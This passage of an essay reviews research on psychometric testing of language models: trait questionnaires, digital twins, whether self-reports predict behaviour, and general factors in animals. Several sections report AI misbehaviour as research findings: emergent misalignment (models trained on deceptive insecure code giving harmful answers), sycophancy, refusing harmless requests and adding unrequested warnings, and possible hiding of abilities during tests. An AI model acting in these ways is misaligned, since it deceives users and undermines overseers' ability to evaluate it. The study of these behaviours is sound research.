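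Answers like these would fail the comparison between same-trait and other-trait correlations, because each scale would correlate as strongly with measures of other traits as with measures of its own. Flan-PaLM 540B passed that comparison, so its total scores distinguish the traits to some extent. Going by the figures, scores for different traits still had an average absolute correlation of about 0.39. The 1,250 respondents also came from only 50 personas, so they provide less information than 1,250 independent respondents would.

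A clear mismatch can count as agreement if the criterion is loose enough. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a theory of why people accept new technology, using questions about Amazon's product recommendations. The theory predicts that people who find the recommendations useful and easy to use will be more willing to buy. The researchers ran four models from the GPT and LLaMA families 500 times each and surveyed 248 people.

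Li's team estimated how many standard deviations the intention to buy rises when one of these ratings rises by one standard deviation and the other stays fixed. In people, the figures were 0.65 for ease of use and 0.22 for usefulness. In GPT-4o, they were 0.30 and 0.46, and usefulness mattered more in the other three models too. The team counted this as a match because all the figures were positive and statistically significant. A shop that relied on the models would focus on usefulness, even though its customers cared much more about ease of use.

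The team's method of varying the answers may also have made a positive result likely. Each run began with a random answer to a random question, and the model answered the rest in light of what came before. All 13 statements were favourable to the recommendations or to Amazon. If a run that started with a low answer tended to stay low, all three scales would correlate positively whether or not the theory was true.

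### A model's own variation and its knowledge of people

Correlations across personas mostly reflect what a model has learned from human writing about which characteristics go together, even when they match those found in people. To study a model's own personality, researchers have to look at how its answers vary without an assigned persona, or at how models differ from one another.

A single model's scores often lack the stability that psychologists expect of a trait. In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same scales repeatedly and in reworded versions. The models' scores varied significantly more between tests than people's did and were very sensitive to wording.

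Language models' answers seem to differ most along one broad dimension. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) covers 50 models and 45 human questionnaires, with neutral prompts. The first principal component accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models. If we treat the data as one score per questionnaire, each scored in the direction that fits the component, the average correlation between questionnaires could be at most about 0.46. That limit is similar to the average correlation between mental tests in people, and very different from what five fairly separate personality factors would produce.

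We can't tell from the percentage alone what the component is. A tendency to agree could produce it, and so could training that teaches some models more thoroughly than others to describe themselves as calm, kind and helpful, because that would shift scores on many questionnaires at once.

In *Personality Without Persons*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) ask whether Big Five questionnaires describe language models appropriately, whether they capture differences between models, and whether they reflect internal factors like those in people. The answer to all three questions could still be no even if a model reproduced the human factors perfectly while playing characters.

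### Digital twins

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* tests a model's knowledge of people more directly, because each simulated respondent represents a real person whose answers are available. The researchers gave the models different amounts of information about each person, from basic demographics to a full set of earlier survey answers.

Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced the five groups of Big Five items with every kind of input, gpt-oss-120b with four kinds, DeepSeek V4-Flash with three and Qwen 3.5 Plus with one. Most of the remaining comparisons matched after the researchers removed some items. These results are much better than those Sühr's team got from GPT-4 in 2023.

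However, Gemma formed the five groups even when it received only demographic information, and with so little information the twins' answers to individual items matched the real people's poorly. The grouping therefore came mostly from what the model had learned about the statements in general, so it is not evidence that a twin resembles the person it stands for.

The twins' loadings also never fully matched the human ones. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, which were often stronger in the twins, so a person and a twin with the same openness score could have reached it through different patterns of answers. The twins' answers varied less than people's and were closer to the average.

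How accurate the twins seem depends on which correlation a researcher reports. A profile correlation compares one person's answers across many items with the twin's. It can be high simply because the twin gives high answers to statements that nearly everyone accepts. An item-level correlation measures whether the people who gave higher answers to a single item have twins who did too. The twins did consistently better on profile correlations, but researchers studying how two traits vary across people need the differences that item-level correlations measure.

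On a second Big Five questionnaire, the human answers mixed items from agreeableness, openness and neuroticism instead of forming five clean groups. The twins' answers were mixed too, and fewer than half of the items had loadings significantly different from the human ones. A simulation that doesn't match the textbook factors may therefore still resemble the people it simulates, so these studies need human answers to the same questionnaire.

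Some relations had the wrong sign. People who think something is risky usually also think it has fewer benefits, but perceived risk and perceived benefit correlated positively among twins made with Qwen 2.5 Max. A model can apparently reproduce the main personality factors, which psychologists have written about at length, and still reverse a less famous relation.

The researchers tried to correct the twins' answers afterwards. Forcing them to match the distribution of the human answers made the item-level correlations worse. Correcting them with real answers from a quarter or half of the sample worked better, and improved the relations between the traits and other scales. But this correction requires many real respondents, which removes part of the reason for using twins.

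### Are simulated correlations too strong?

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, tested how well language models reproduce the correlations among human traits. For each of 816 people in China, they gave a model the person's 20 answers to a short Big Five questionnaire and asked it to predict that person's answers on nine other scales, including anxiety, perceived stress and resilience. They then computed the correlations among all the scales separately for the predictions and the real answers.

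The correlations in the models' predictions had almost the same pattern as the human correlations, with R² above 0.88. The predictions matched which traits go together and in which direction, but the slope was above 1 for every language model tested, so they overstated how strong the relations were. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, R² was 0.92 and the slope was 1.42, so a human correlation of 0.30 became about 0.43 in the predictions.

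Liu and colleagues think that random error in people's answers weakens human correlations, and that the models remove this error. The predicted answers were more internally consistent than the human ones, at 0.87 compared with 0.75. When they kept only the 309 people who had answered more slowly, and presumably more carefully, the human correlations became about 8% stronger. When they added random noise to a set of model predictions, the slope fell from 1.55 to 1.12.

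Less random error can explain only part of the effect. If two traits had the same true relation in people and in the predictions, reliabilities of 0.75 for people and 0.87 for the predictions would give a slope of 0.87 / 0.75, or 1.16. Even predictions without any random error would give only 1 / 0.75, or 1.33. The actual slope was 1.41 among the nine predicted scales, leaving out the Big Five answers. The calculation is rough because it uses average reliabilities, but much of the effect remains unexplained.

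Another likely cause is that the model predicts every scale from the same 20 answers. Suppose stress and anxiety each correlate at 0.60 with neuroticism and are otherwise unrelated. In people, they will correlate at 0.36, because each also depends on other things, such as work or health. A model given only a person's neuroticism score has to base both predictions on it, so the predictions may correlate almost perfectly. Adding noise would weaken the correlations under this explanation too, so the noise experiment can't show which explanation is right.

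A simple statistical method that based its predictions on the most similar people in the data had a lower slope than any of the language models. This suggests that the models may add some exaggeration of their own. Reasoning from types is one possible source. Before predicting, the models that reason at length often summarised the 20 answers as a short character sketch, such as a sensitive, pessimistic person who worries a lot, leaving out whatever didn't fit.

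The models' written reasoning supports this. Liu's team compared the weight the reasoning gave to Big Five answers in each prediction with their weight in a statistical model fitted to the human data. For whole traits, the weights correlated at 0.98, so the language models were accurate about, for example, how much neuroticism should matter for anxiety. For single statements, the correlation was only 0.21, so they were poor at identifying which statements about neuroticism were most informative.

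Simulated correlations can also be too weak. In the study of Amazon's recommendations, ease of use correlated with the intention to buy at 0.75 in people, but at only 0.23 to 0.54 in the four models. (The labels in the paper's correlation tables appear to be in the wrong order, so these figures follow the order that reproduces its other results.) The models were given only a random first answer and no information about any real person, so little in their input would lead them to reproduce the differences among real shoppers. The direction of the error seems to depend on how researchers make the simulated respondents differ, so shrinking all simulated correlations by the same amount can't fix it.

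### Have newer models changed the answer?

Models that answer as themselves still have the problem found in 2023. The comparison of 56 models includes much newer ones than GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and they still differ mainly in how readily they agree. The effect is weaker in proprietary models, which may mean that better models have less of it, as GPT-4 did in 2023, but the evidence is limited.

Results for models that answer as other people look better in 2026. Several recent models recover the five groups, which GPT-4 did not. But the digital twins usually received far more information than a few lines of personal description, and the researchers used a different questionnaire and a different method of finding groups. None of these studies repeated the 2023 procedure on newer models, so we can't say how much of the improvement comes from the models. Flan-PaLM 540B had already done well on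 its own tests by 2023.

Newer models aren't consistently more human-like. The digital-twin study also checked 16 well-known effects from research on judgment, such as people's tendency to keep investing in something because of money already spent. Twins made with DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, compared with 7 for two earlier DeepSeek models. But twins made with Gemma-4-31B-it, which recovered the Big Five groups best, reproduced only 5.

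## Does what a model says about itself predict how it behaves?

Questionnaires have so far been a poor way to find out which language models are more cautious, agreeable or original than others. Models' self-descriptions better reflect how extra training has changed their behaviour. It is harder to say whether models describe themselves less accurately than people do, because people's self-descriptions also predict behaviour less well than one might expect.

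### How accurate are people?

Psychologists often check a person's self-report against ratings by someone else. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, combined studies of 44,178 people. Across the Big Five traits, people's ratings of themselves correlated with one other person's ratings of them at 0.29 to 0.41. The correlation was 0.37 to 0.48 for family members but only 0.08 to 0.22 for strangers, who often based their ratings on little more than a short recording.

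*Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis covering 33,033 people, found an average difference of only 0.038 standard deviations between people's ratings of themselves and other people's ratings of them, so people don't generally describe themselves more favourably than others do.

People's self-reports of personality predict broad outcomes, such as divorce and occupational attainment, better than they predict behaviour in a single task. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites a finding by Dang, King and Inzlicht that self-reports and behavioural measures of the same trait, such as self-control, correlate at only about 0 to 0.20. A single task measures behaviour on one occasion, which depends partly on chance. Connelly and Ones found that ratings by other people predicted two broad outcomes, academic achievement and job performance, considerably better than self-ratings did.

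For some traits, people's self-reports can correlate with observers' ratings of a short sample of their behaviour. In *Affective and interpersonal expression in young adults during simulated interviews*, which had 55 participants, the correlation was 0.41 for extraversion and 0.33 for agreeableness. The correlations for the other four traits were too weak to distinguish from chance.

### Human questionnaires and models' behaviour

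Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation, then tested them on tasks adapted from psychology. To measure risk-taking, they had each model decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some earned points and others lost them. To measure sycophancy, they asked each model for an answer to a moral dilemma, then repeated the dilemma with a user's opposing opinion and checked whether the answer changed. Other tasks measured stereotyping and whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

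About 24% of the relations between self-reported traits and behaviour on tasks were statistically significant, more than the 5% expected by chance, so the self-reports may contain some information about behaviour. But only 52% of the significant relations were in the same direction as in people, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Weak relations in people can't easily explain this result. If a trait and a task correlated at 0.10 in people, only about 69% of studies with 27 people would find the right sign (Han's team ran each model 27 times). But among the studies that found a significant correlation, about nine in ten would have the right sign.

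The largest models did somewhat better. Counting all relations, significant or not, 68% were in the same direction as in people for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B. Only the Qwen result was clearly above chance, and one such result among 12 models could be luck. Each model's figure also comes from comparing runs of that model, so it doesn't show whether models that report more self-control take fewer risks than other models.

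These results may mean that models' self-reports are uninformative, or that traits such as extraversion are the wrong ones to ask about, since the Big Five groups mostly don't appear when models answer as themselves.

### A questionnaire written for models

Juan Manuel Contreras tried to separate these explanations in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He wrote 300 items about habits that researchers have documented in chatbots, such as flattering users, refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested warnings. One item reads "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." In March 2026, 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each in a new conversation.

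Contreras found five factors in the answers and kept 100 statements to measure them. The factors were responsiveness (adapting to the user), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment), guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness (originality and strong opinions), and verbosity (unrequested additions). They differed from the Big Five. The largest correlation between the two sets was 0.53, and no correlation was significant after he corrected for the number of comparisons.

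To measure behaviour, he gave each model 20 everyday requests, five times each, which produced 2,500 responses. He then had 151 people rate a sample of 300. They judged, for example, whether the AI "held back from fully engaging with what was asked". Three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the full set, except that none rated models from its own company. Contreras averaged the scores for each model and correlated them across the 25 models:

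| Factor | Self-report and human raters | Self-report and AI judges | Human raters and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and AI judges agreed fairly well, so the models differ in ways observers can see. The models' self-reports barely reflected these differences. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it 1.92 standard deviations above average on guardedness. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as 1.98 standard deviations less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly above average.

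Verbosity is a partial exception. Excluding it lowers the average correlation between self-reports and human ratings from 0.09 to 0.01. But self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote, and somewhat more strongly, at 0.35, with unrequested offers of further help. A user who wants shorter answers would learn more by counting the words in a few responses than by asking the model.

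### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Weak correlations could also result from careless or inconsistent ratings. To check this, Contreras repeatedly split each model's human ratings into two random halves and measured how well the halves agreed across the 25 models. After adjusting for the smaller number of ratings in each half, he found that reliability ranged from 0.31 for deference and verbosity to 0.62 for guardedness.

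He then applied the standard correction for random error. When the two measures have different reliabilities, r₁ and r₂, an observed correlation r becomes

r / √(r₁ × r₂).

For guardedness, the self-reports had a reliability of 0.975 and the human ratings 0.62. The square root of their product is 0.78, the highest correlation we could expect to observe. Dividing the observed correlation of −0.14 by 0.78 gives a corrected correlation of −0.18. Unreliable ratings therefore can't explain why self-reported guardedness doesn't match people's judgments. The corrected correlations for responsiveness, boldness and deference are also small, at 0.26, 0.14 and −0.18.

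The corrected correlation for verbosity is high, at 0.71, but very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the uncorrected correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The correction widens this to about −0.3 to 1.3, although a true correlation can't exceed 1.

Correction also allows a fairer comparison with people. The raters saw only a few responses from each model, so they resemble strangers more than friends or family. Connelly and Ones's corrected correlations between self-ratings and strangers' ratings range from 0.22 to 0.43 and average 0.31, while the five corrected figures for models average 0.15. On these estimates, the models' self-reports are about half as accurate as people's, a much smaller gap than a comparison with family members would suggest. The models' task was also easier in one respect, because the questionnaire asked about the same kinds of behaviour that the raters judged.

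### Why consistent answers can still be wrong

The questionnaire passed the usual checks of internal consistency, with its five factors scoring between 0.93 and 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. High reliability makes a strong correlation with behaviour possible but doesn't guarantee one, because a model can describe itself consistently and still be wrong.

Training may give models a prepared way of describing themselves. Han and colleagues compared six models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. After this training, the models' Big Five answers varied 40% less, and self-regulation was related to the other traits much as it is in people. These more coherent self-reports still didn't reliably predict behaviour. Contreras suggests that such training teaches a model to describe itself as a helpful assistant without making its behaviour match the description.

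His scoring key suggests another reason. In four of the five scales, which contain 81 statements, agreement always counts in the same direction. A model gets a high responsiveness score by disagreeing with all 29 statements on that scale, including two that are close to opposites, that it treats instructions as a starting point and that it follows them exactly. A model that readily agrees with any statement will therefore score lower on responsiveness and deference, and higher on guardedness and boldness, however it behaves.

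Differences in readiness to agree would also raise internal consistency, as Contreras acknowledges. They would make responsiveness correlate negatively with boldness, and deference with guardedness, and both correlations are strongly negative (−0.63 and −0.64). But most of the scales are only weakly related, so these differences can't explain all the results.

The study therefore doesn't fully separate the two explanations. Contreras replaced the human traits, so the Big Five can't explain the gap between self-report and behaviour. But he kept the human format, in which respondents rate their agreement on a five-point scale, and that format may explain some of the gap.

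Another part of the study supports this. In sixty of the items, the model read about a situation and chose one of four responses. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on the rated statements about the same habits, with an average correlation of −0.07. The situation scores may be imprecise because there were only five situations per habit. Still, if two questionnaires about the same habit rank the models differently, at least one of them will be a poor guide to behaviour.

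### When AI judges make a self-report look valid

Many developers use language models as judges because human raters are slow and expensive. On responsiveness, the self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. A developer who checked the questionnaire against AI judges alone would probably have mistakenly concluded that it worked.

The judges and the self-reports may share a bias. Developers train most chatbots towards similar ideas of what a helpful assistant sounds like, and those ideas could affect both how a model describes itself and how it judges another model's answer. Agreement among several judges wouldn't rule this out, just as the models' agreement about exam difficulty didn't make their estimates accurate.

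Obvious features of the text don't explain the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings, which rose from 0.53 to 0.67 when Contreras held length, formatting and the use of exclamation marks fixed. Length did strongly affect the judges' verbosity ratings, which had a correlation of 0.87 with word count. For people's verbosity ratings, the correlation with word count was 0.44.

The evidence for a shared bias is still weak. If a single quality explained all the agreement among self-reports, judges and people, the correlation between self-reports and people would be at least the product of the other two correlations, 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed correlation is only 0.18, but the difference could be due to chance. The gap between 0.53 and 0.18 is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.042), but with five factors to compare, at least one result that strong would occur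 by chance about 19% of the time if the tests were independent.

We don't know how common this problem is, but it is easy to guard against. A developer can have people rate a small sample of the same responses and check whether the self-reports also correlate with the human ratings.

### How much can 25 models show?

If the true correlation for verbosity is 0.40, a study of 25 independent models would detect it only about half the time. Contreras estimates that detecting it 80% of the time would take about 50 models. If the true correlation is 0.20, which is about as high as correlations with single behavioural tasks get in people, a study of 25 models would detect it only about 16% of the time. For most of the factors, the results are therefore stronger evidence against a strong relation than against a weak one.

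The models also aren't independent, because four of the developers each contributed several. This matters most for the verbosity factor, whose structure changes considerably without OpenAI's four models. The factor's correlation with human ratings stays positive whichever developer is left out, ranging from 0.20 to 0.47.

The choice of requests may matter too, since a model has little chance to show caution when someone asks for a restaurant recommendation. On the four requests meant to reveal guardedness, self-reports correlated with human ratings at 0.35 instead of −0.14. This could be due to chance, as each model had only six to nine ratings on average for these requests. On the four requests meant to reveal responsiveness, the correlation was −0.42, but the ratings had a reliability of about zero. A larger set of requests that call for caution would be a much better test.

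Earlier versions of the study reported a positive correlation for guardedness across all the requests. That result came from a scoring error, which Contreras has since corrected.

### Describing a change in behaviour

Models' self-descriptions look more accurate when researchers change a model and then ask about its behaviour. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 models on data that cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, becomes harmful more generally. They then trained the models on data that reverse the effect. The misaligned models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned models did.

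Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that a model's answers can provide useful information about its safety. But the training could also make a model give alarming answers to almost any question, including questions about itself. The self-rating would then be another effect of the training rather than an accurate description of how the model changed. It could still be useful as a warning, though it might not show what kind of harm to expect.

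In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave in new ways by adding a tiny set of adjustable numbers and leaving the original network unchanged. Even this small change was enough for the models to describe their new behaviour accurately, although nobody had trained them to describe it. The ability was limited to particular kinds of task, so a model that accurately describes one trained habit may be wrong about another.

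These findings are consistent with the weak correlations across models. Suppose three models rate their own harmfulness at 2, 3 and 4 out of 10, while observers rate them at 3, 1 and 3, so the correlation is zero. If harmful training then raises all six ratings by four points, each model's self-rating correctly shows that it has become worse, but the correlation is still zero. Each model may use the scale in its own way, which makes comparisons between models unreliable even when a change within one model is informative.

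A change in self-report can also be misleading, because an instruction can change what a model says about itself with little effect on how it behaves. Han and colleagues told models to act as agreeable characters, then tried to detect the instruction from the models' self-reports and from their sycophancy, or how often they gave in to a user's opinion. In a typical result, a rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the instruction was present by about 52, while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03.

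Such instructions can affect other behaviour, as they did in the simulations of Milgram's experiment. Serapio-García and colleagues also found that persona prompts shifted models' writing in the expected direction. A persona may affect the tone of a reply or a role-played scene more than choices about cards or moral dilemmas. Someone who uses a persona prompt to make a model more careful should therefore test the decisions the prompt is meant to improve.

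More specific questions might also make self-reports better predictors of behaviour. In psychology, the Theory of Planned Behavior predicts what people will do from their attitudes and intentions towards a particular action. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) gives the correlation between these predictions and people's behaviour as about 0.47, much higher than is usual for broad traits. The study compares this approach with the Big Five in 11 models, and varies whether the self-report and the task are in the same conversation. When they are, a model can read its earlier answers and act consistently with them, so a match between self-report and behaviour may not carry over to a new conversation.

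For now, self-reports seem most useful for monitoring a single model. A developer could ask it the same questions before and after further training and treat a sudden change in its answers as a reason to test its behaviour. Unchanged answers would be much weaker evidence that nothing had gone wrong. Bozoukov and colleagues point out that a model that can describe its own behaviour may also be better at hiding its true abilities during a test.

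## How can one tell whether a correlation belongs to one class of system?

Employers often throw out job applications that contain spelling mistakes. This is a fair rule for people, because careful, well-educated people tend to spell well and reason clearly. It is little use for judging language models, nearly all of which spell well whether or not they reason well. The correlation between spelling and reasoning depends on differences in care and schooling, so it is specific to people.

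Most cases are harder to judge. A poor test can hide a correlation that really exists in machines, and a correlation that appears in both people and machines may have a different cause in each. Researchers can narrow down the possibilities with six checks, each of which leaves something open:

| Check | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| State the population and what varies in it | A comparison of two different kinds of correlation | Whether the correlation is real |
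| Draw the causes in people and in machines | The assumption that human causes must also operate in machines | Causes nobody has thought of |
| Look in other classes of system | The idea that only one class has the correlation | Whether the cause is the same everywhere |
| Hold size, date and family fixed | The idea that these alone produce it | Confounders nobody measured |
| Change one trait and measure the other | The idea that the traits only share a cause | Whether ordinary differences arise in the same way |
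| Predict systems left out of the analysis | A pattern due to chance in the first sample | Whether it will survive new training methods |

### Which differences, and what causes them?

Researchers who study animal minds compare both individuals and species, so they have to specify which population they mean. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) use g for a general factor across individuals of one species and G for one across species. Either can exist without the other. If chimpanzees outperform lemurs at every task, but a chimpanzee who is good at one task is no better than other chimpanzees at the rest, there is a G but no g.

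Studies that pool individuals from several species have found the least evidence for a general factor of either kind. One such study, by Amici and co-authors, covered 99 animals from seven primate species and 17 tasks. Burkart and colleagues suggest that chance affects an individual's score much more than it affects a species average. They also point out that the sample size for finding G in such a study is only the number of species. A table that mixes repeated runs of seven language models has the same weakness.

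The next step is to list what could make the two traits vary together in each class. For example, schooling might link arithmetic with vocabulary in people, while training compute links them in language models.

It is hard to know in advance which causes people and machines share. The philosopher Daniel Steel, whose book Trott discusses in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, calls this the problem of extrapolation. The circle is that we can't be sure a human cause works the same way in machines until we have studied machines, and by then we hardly need the human result. Steel proposes comparing the two only at the stages of the causal process where they are most likely to differ. For spelling and reasoning, that means checking whether carelessness produces both kinds of mistake in a language model.

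### General factors in other animals

A correlation that also appears in mice does not require language or schooling. Most research on such correlations has studied the general factor. Mice that do well at one learning task, such as telling odours apart, tend to do well at others, such as finding their way through a maze. According to Burkart and colleagues, a single factor usually explains 30 to 40% of the variance, slightly less than in people.

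Fear, hunger or poor eyesight could also make a mouse do badly at everything. Matzel and co-authors therefore compared the general factor (g) in 43 mice with 21 measures of exploration, movement, senses, fitness and stress. General activity, sensory and motor ability, and direct measures of fear didn't explain it. Other studies found that mice with a higher g were better at working out what an unfamiliar item meant by ruling out the familiar ones, and that training mice's working memory raised g.

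The evidence from apes is less consistent. Herrmann and co-authors found no general factor in 106 chimpanzees, but they also found none in 105 two-year-old children who took the same tests. Since the tests failed to detect the factor in human children, they are poor evidence that chimpanzees lack it. Hopkins and co-authors later gave 99 chimpanzees a slightly altered version of the tests and found a general factor. Their result changed when they rotated the factors, which makes the loadings easier to read but spreads a general factor over several narrower ones.

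The pattern is stronger across species. In an analysis of 24 groups of primates on nine kinds of task, a single G correctly predicted 85% of the rankings, and great apes ranked highest. The pattern is stronger partly because the animals vary so widely. Burkart and colleagues point out that a sample running from lemurs to great apes will give a larger general factor than the same number of closely related species. Leaderboards that list both tiny and enormous language models give a larger general factor for a similar reason.

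Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2024), in *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)*, extend the claim to insects. They reanalysed data on bees that had learned to link a colour or an odour with sugar, then to reverse the link, and then to respond to each of two signals alone but not to both together. One factor explained 46.8% of the variance in the colour experiment and 52.3% in the odour experiment, about as much as in people.

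This evidence is much weaker than that from the mouse studies. Three tests have only three correlations between them, and a one-factor model has three loadings to adjust, so it can nearly always reproduce three positive correlations exactly. In the odour experiment, simple learning had a loading of 0.997, so the "general" factor is almost identical to the score on that one test. The samples were also tiny. The colour experiment had about 29 bees, and its loadings imply a correlation of 0.25 between the two harder tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.13 to 0.56. The researchers who collected the data thought their samples were too small to reveal a general factor, and Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues themselves call independent replication crucial.

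Even a well-established factor needn't be intelligence in the everyday sense. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make this objection in the title of their reply to Burkart and colleagues, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. In *Domains of generality*, Buskell and Halina add that Burkart and colleagues use "general intelligence" in several senses that aren't equivalent. A factor found in maze performance may fit one of these senses but not another, such as the ability to reason flexibly about new problems.

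Burkart and her co-authors accept that a statistical factor needs further support. They propose checking, for example, whether it predicts success on very difficult problems, whether animals with more of it can apply a solution from one kind of problem to another, and whether it helps them in the wild. By 2017 researchers had done the first check in rodents, but nobody had done the other two in rodents or primates.

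The animal results make it unlikely that the general factor belongs only to people. They also make its presence in language models less remarkable, because a population whose members differ in overall quality will tend to have one. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and co-authors suggest that some bees may have more neurons or fewer harmful mutations than others. Differences in neuron count could have the same effect in bees as differences in parameter count have in language models, although bees and models otherwise have little in common. The narrower groups of abilities beneath the general factor may therefore be a better test of whether models resemble people.

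### Do groups of people have a general factor?

In 2010 Anita Woolley and co-authors reported that human groups also have a general factor of ability. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others, and this "collective intelligence" correlated only weakly with the members' own intelligence. If so, you could learn little about a team's general ability by testing its members one at a time.

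Critics doubt that the group factor is anything new. According to Peñaherrera-Aguirre and co-authors, the finding failed to replicate, and a 2017 study by Bates and Gupta found that the members' own intelligence explained all of the variance in it. But in 2021 a team that included Woolley pooled 22 studies and again found a group factor, which depended more on how the members worked together than on their individual skill.

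Both sides can accept that groups that do well on one task also do well on others, but they disagree about the cause. Finding the same correlation in more groups won't show which side is right. A better experiment would put the same people into several different groups. If individual ability explains the results, a group's score should be predictable from its members however they are combined.

### Holding other things fixed

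Among language models, holding size or release date fixed weakens the correlations between benchmarks, but most of them remain. In some animal studies, controlling for another factor has removed an apparent difference between groups. Female marmosets and tamarins had seemed better at solving problems than males, but the males were busy watching for danger. When researchers accounted for attention to the task, the males did just as well.

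Related species raise the same problem as related models. Chimpanzees and bonobos are alike partly because they inherited the same traits from a common ancestor, so they count as fewer than two independent cases. Biologists allow for this with a form of regression in which the errors of close relatives are correlated. With this method, Burkart and colleagues found that G still explained about 66% of the variance in self-control across 11 primate species. The G scores and the self-control scores came from separate studies, so a mistake in one study is unlikely to have produced the correlation. Researchers could use the same method for language models when they know which models were built from which others.

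Holding something fixed can also create a correlation. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, describes two fair coins and a bell that rings if either lands heads. The coins don't affect each other, but someone who hears the bell and sees that one coin landed tails knows that the other landed heads. Among the tosses that ring the bell, the two results correlate at −0.5.

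If a company releases a model only if it is good at programming or good at conversation, the two skills will correlate negatively among the models it releases, even if they are unrelated among all the models it trains. A researcher who sees only the released models might conclude that programming practice makes a model worse at conversation. Controlling for size and date wouldn't fix this, because the data would still exclude the unreleased models.

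### Changing one trait

The most direct check is to change one trait and see whether the other changes too. Suppose that, across models, each extra point on test X goes with 0.8 of a point on test Y. A developer then trains one model in a way that raises its score on X by 10 points. If X fully accounts for the relation, the model's score on Y should rise by about 8 points. A rise of only 2 points would suggest that most of the correlation has another source, and that the developer should train for Y directly.

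Experiments on mice have separated two traits in this way. Mice with a higher g also explore more, so bold exploration might improve their test results. When researchers gave mice anti-anxiety drugs, the mice explored more, but their test results didn't improve. The same happened when researchers raised mice among new objects and places. These experiments make it unlikely that a temporary rise in exploration improves test results. Burkart and colleagues think a lifetime of exploring may still help, because a curious animal has more chances to learn.

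The best-known result of this kind in language models is emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and co-authors trained GPT-4o on thousands of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model then gave harmful answers about a fifth of the time, and some answers said that AI should enslave humans. The effect almost vanished when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

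That comparison rules out the simplest explanation, that learning to write bad code damages a model in general, because the code was equally insecure in both cases. The cases differed in whether the one writing the code was deceiving somebody, and the deception seems to be what spread to other behaviour.

Human text is a plausible source of the grouping. In stories and news reports, a person who secretly sabotages a customer's software is usually unkind or dishonest in other ways too. A model trained to predict such text may represent these traits together, so that training one of them also changes the others.

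*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this idea. The researchers recorded the activity inside models reading the test questions before any narrow training, and used it to predict how badly the models would answer particular questions after the training. The predictions worked even with activity from the pretrained model, which hadn't yet learned to act as an assistant. Which questions will be affected therefore seems to be partly determined before the harmful training begins.

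The team also found that the narrow training shifted the model's internal activity in moderately to highly similar ways for the training examples and the unrelated questions. When they varied the learning schedule, they found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well while behaving better in general, so the narrow habit and the broad change were hard to separate in these experiments.

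This evidence doesn't prove that models have learned the trait groupings found in people. The effect was uneven across questions, and the early activity might reflect which questions invite a bad answer. Fictional villains also tend to be more uniformly bad than real people, so a model could have learned a tighter grouping than the one found in people. A stronger test would train new models on text in which saboteurs are otherwise kind and honest. If the grouping comes from text, training these models to write insecure code should affect the rest of their behaviour much less than it does in existing models.

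Fine-tuning is also imprecise, because it can alter every part of a network at once. Emergent misalignment shows that training one bad habit into a model may produce others, but not that ordinary models that write less secure code also tend to be less honest. Ordinary models may write insecure code simply because they are weak programmers.

### Predicting systems left out

A correlation that really applies to a class of system should help predict members that played no part in finding it. To learn whether a human correlation applies to machines, a researcher can compare three predictions for new models. One uses a formula fitted to people, another uses a formula fitted to other models, and the last simply guesses the average for every model. A formula's usefulness is

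1 − (its average squared error) / (the average squared error from guessing the average).

If the average squared errors are 100 for the human formula, 30 for the machine formula and 80 for guessing, the human formula scores −0.25 and the machine formula 0.63. In that case the two traits are related in machines, but the human formula predicts that relation less accurately than guessing does. The new models should come from developers whose other models weren't used to fit the formula. Otherwise a formula may do well because the new models resemble the ones it was fitted to.

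### Do more intelligent systems cooperate more?

All six checks apply to an apparent reversal of a human correlation. Groups of more intelligent people cooperate more when they play the same game repeatedly, but some language models have cooperated less when they reasoned more. A real reversal would be worrying because developers keep making models better at reasoning.

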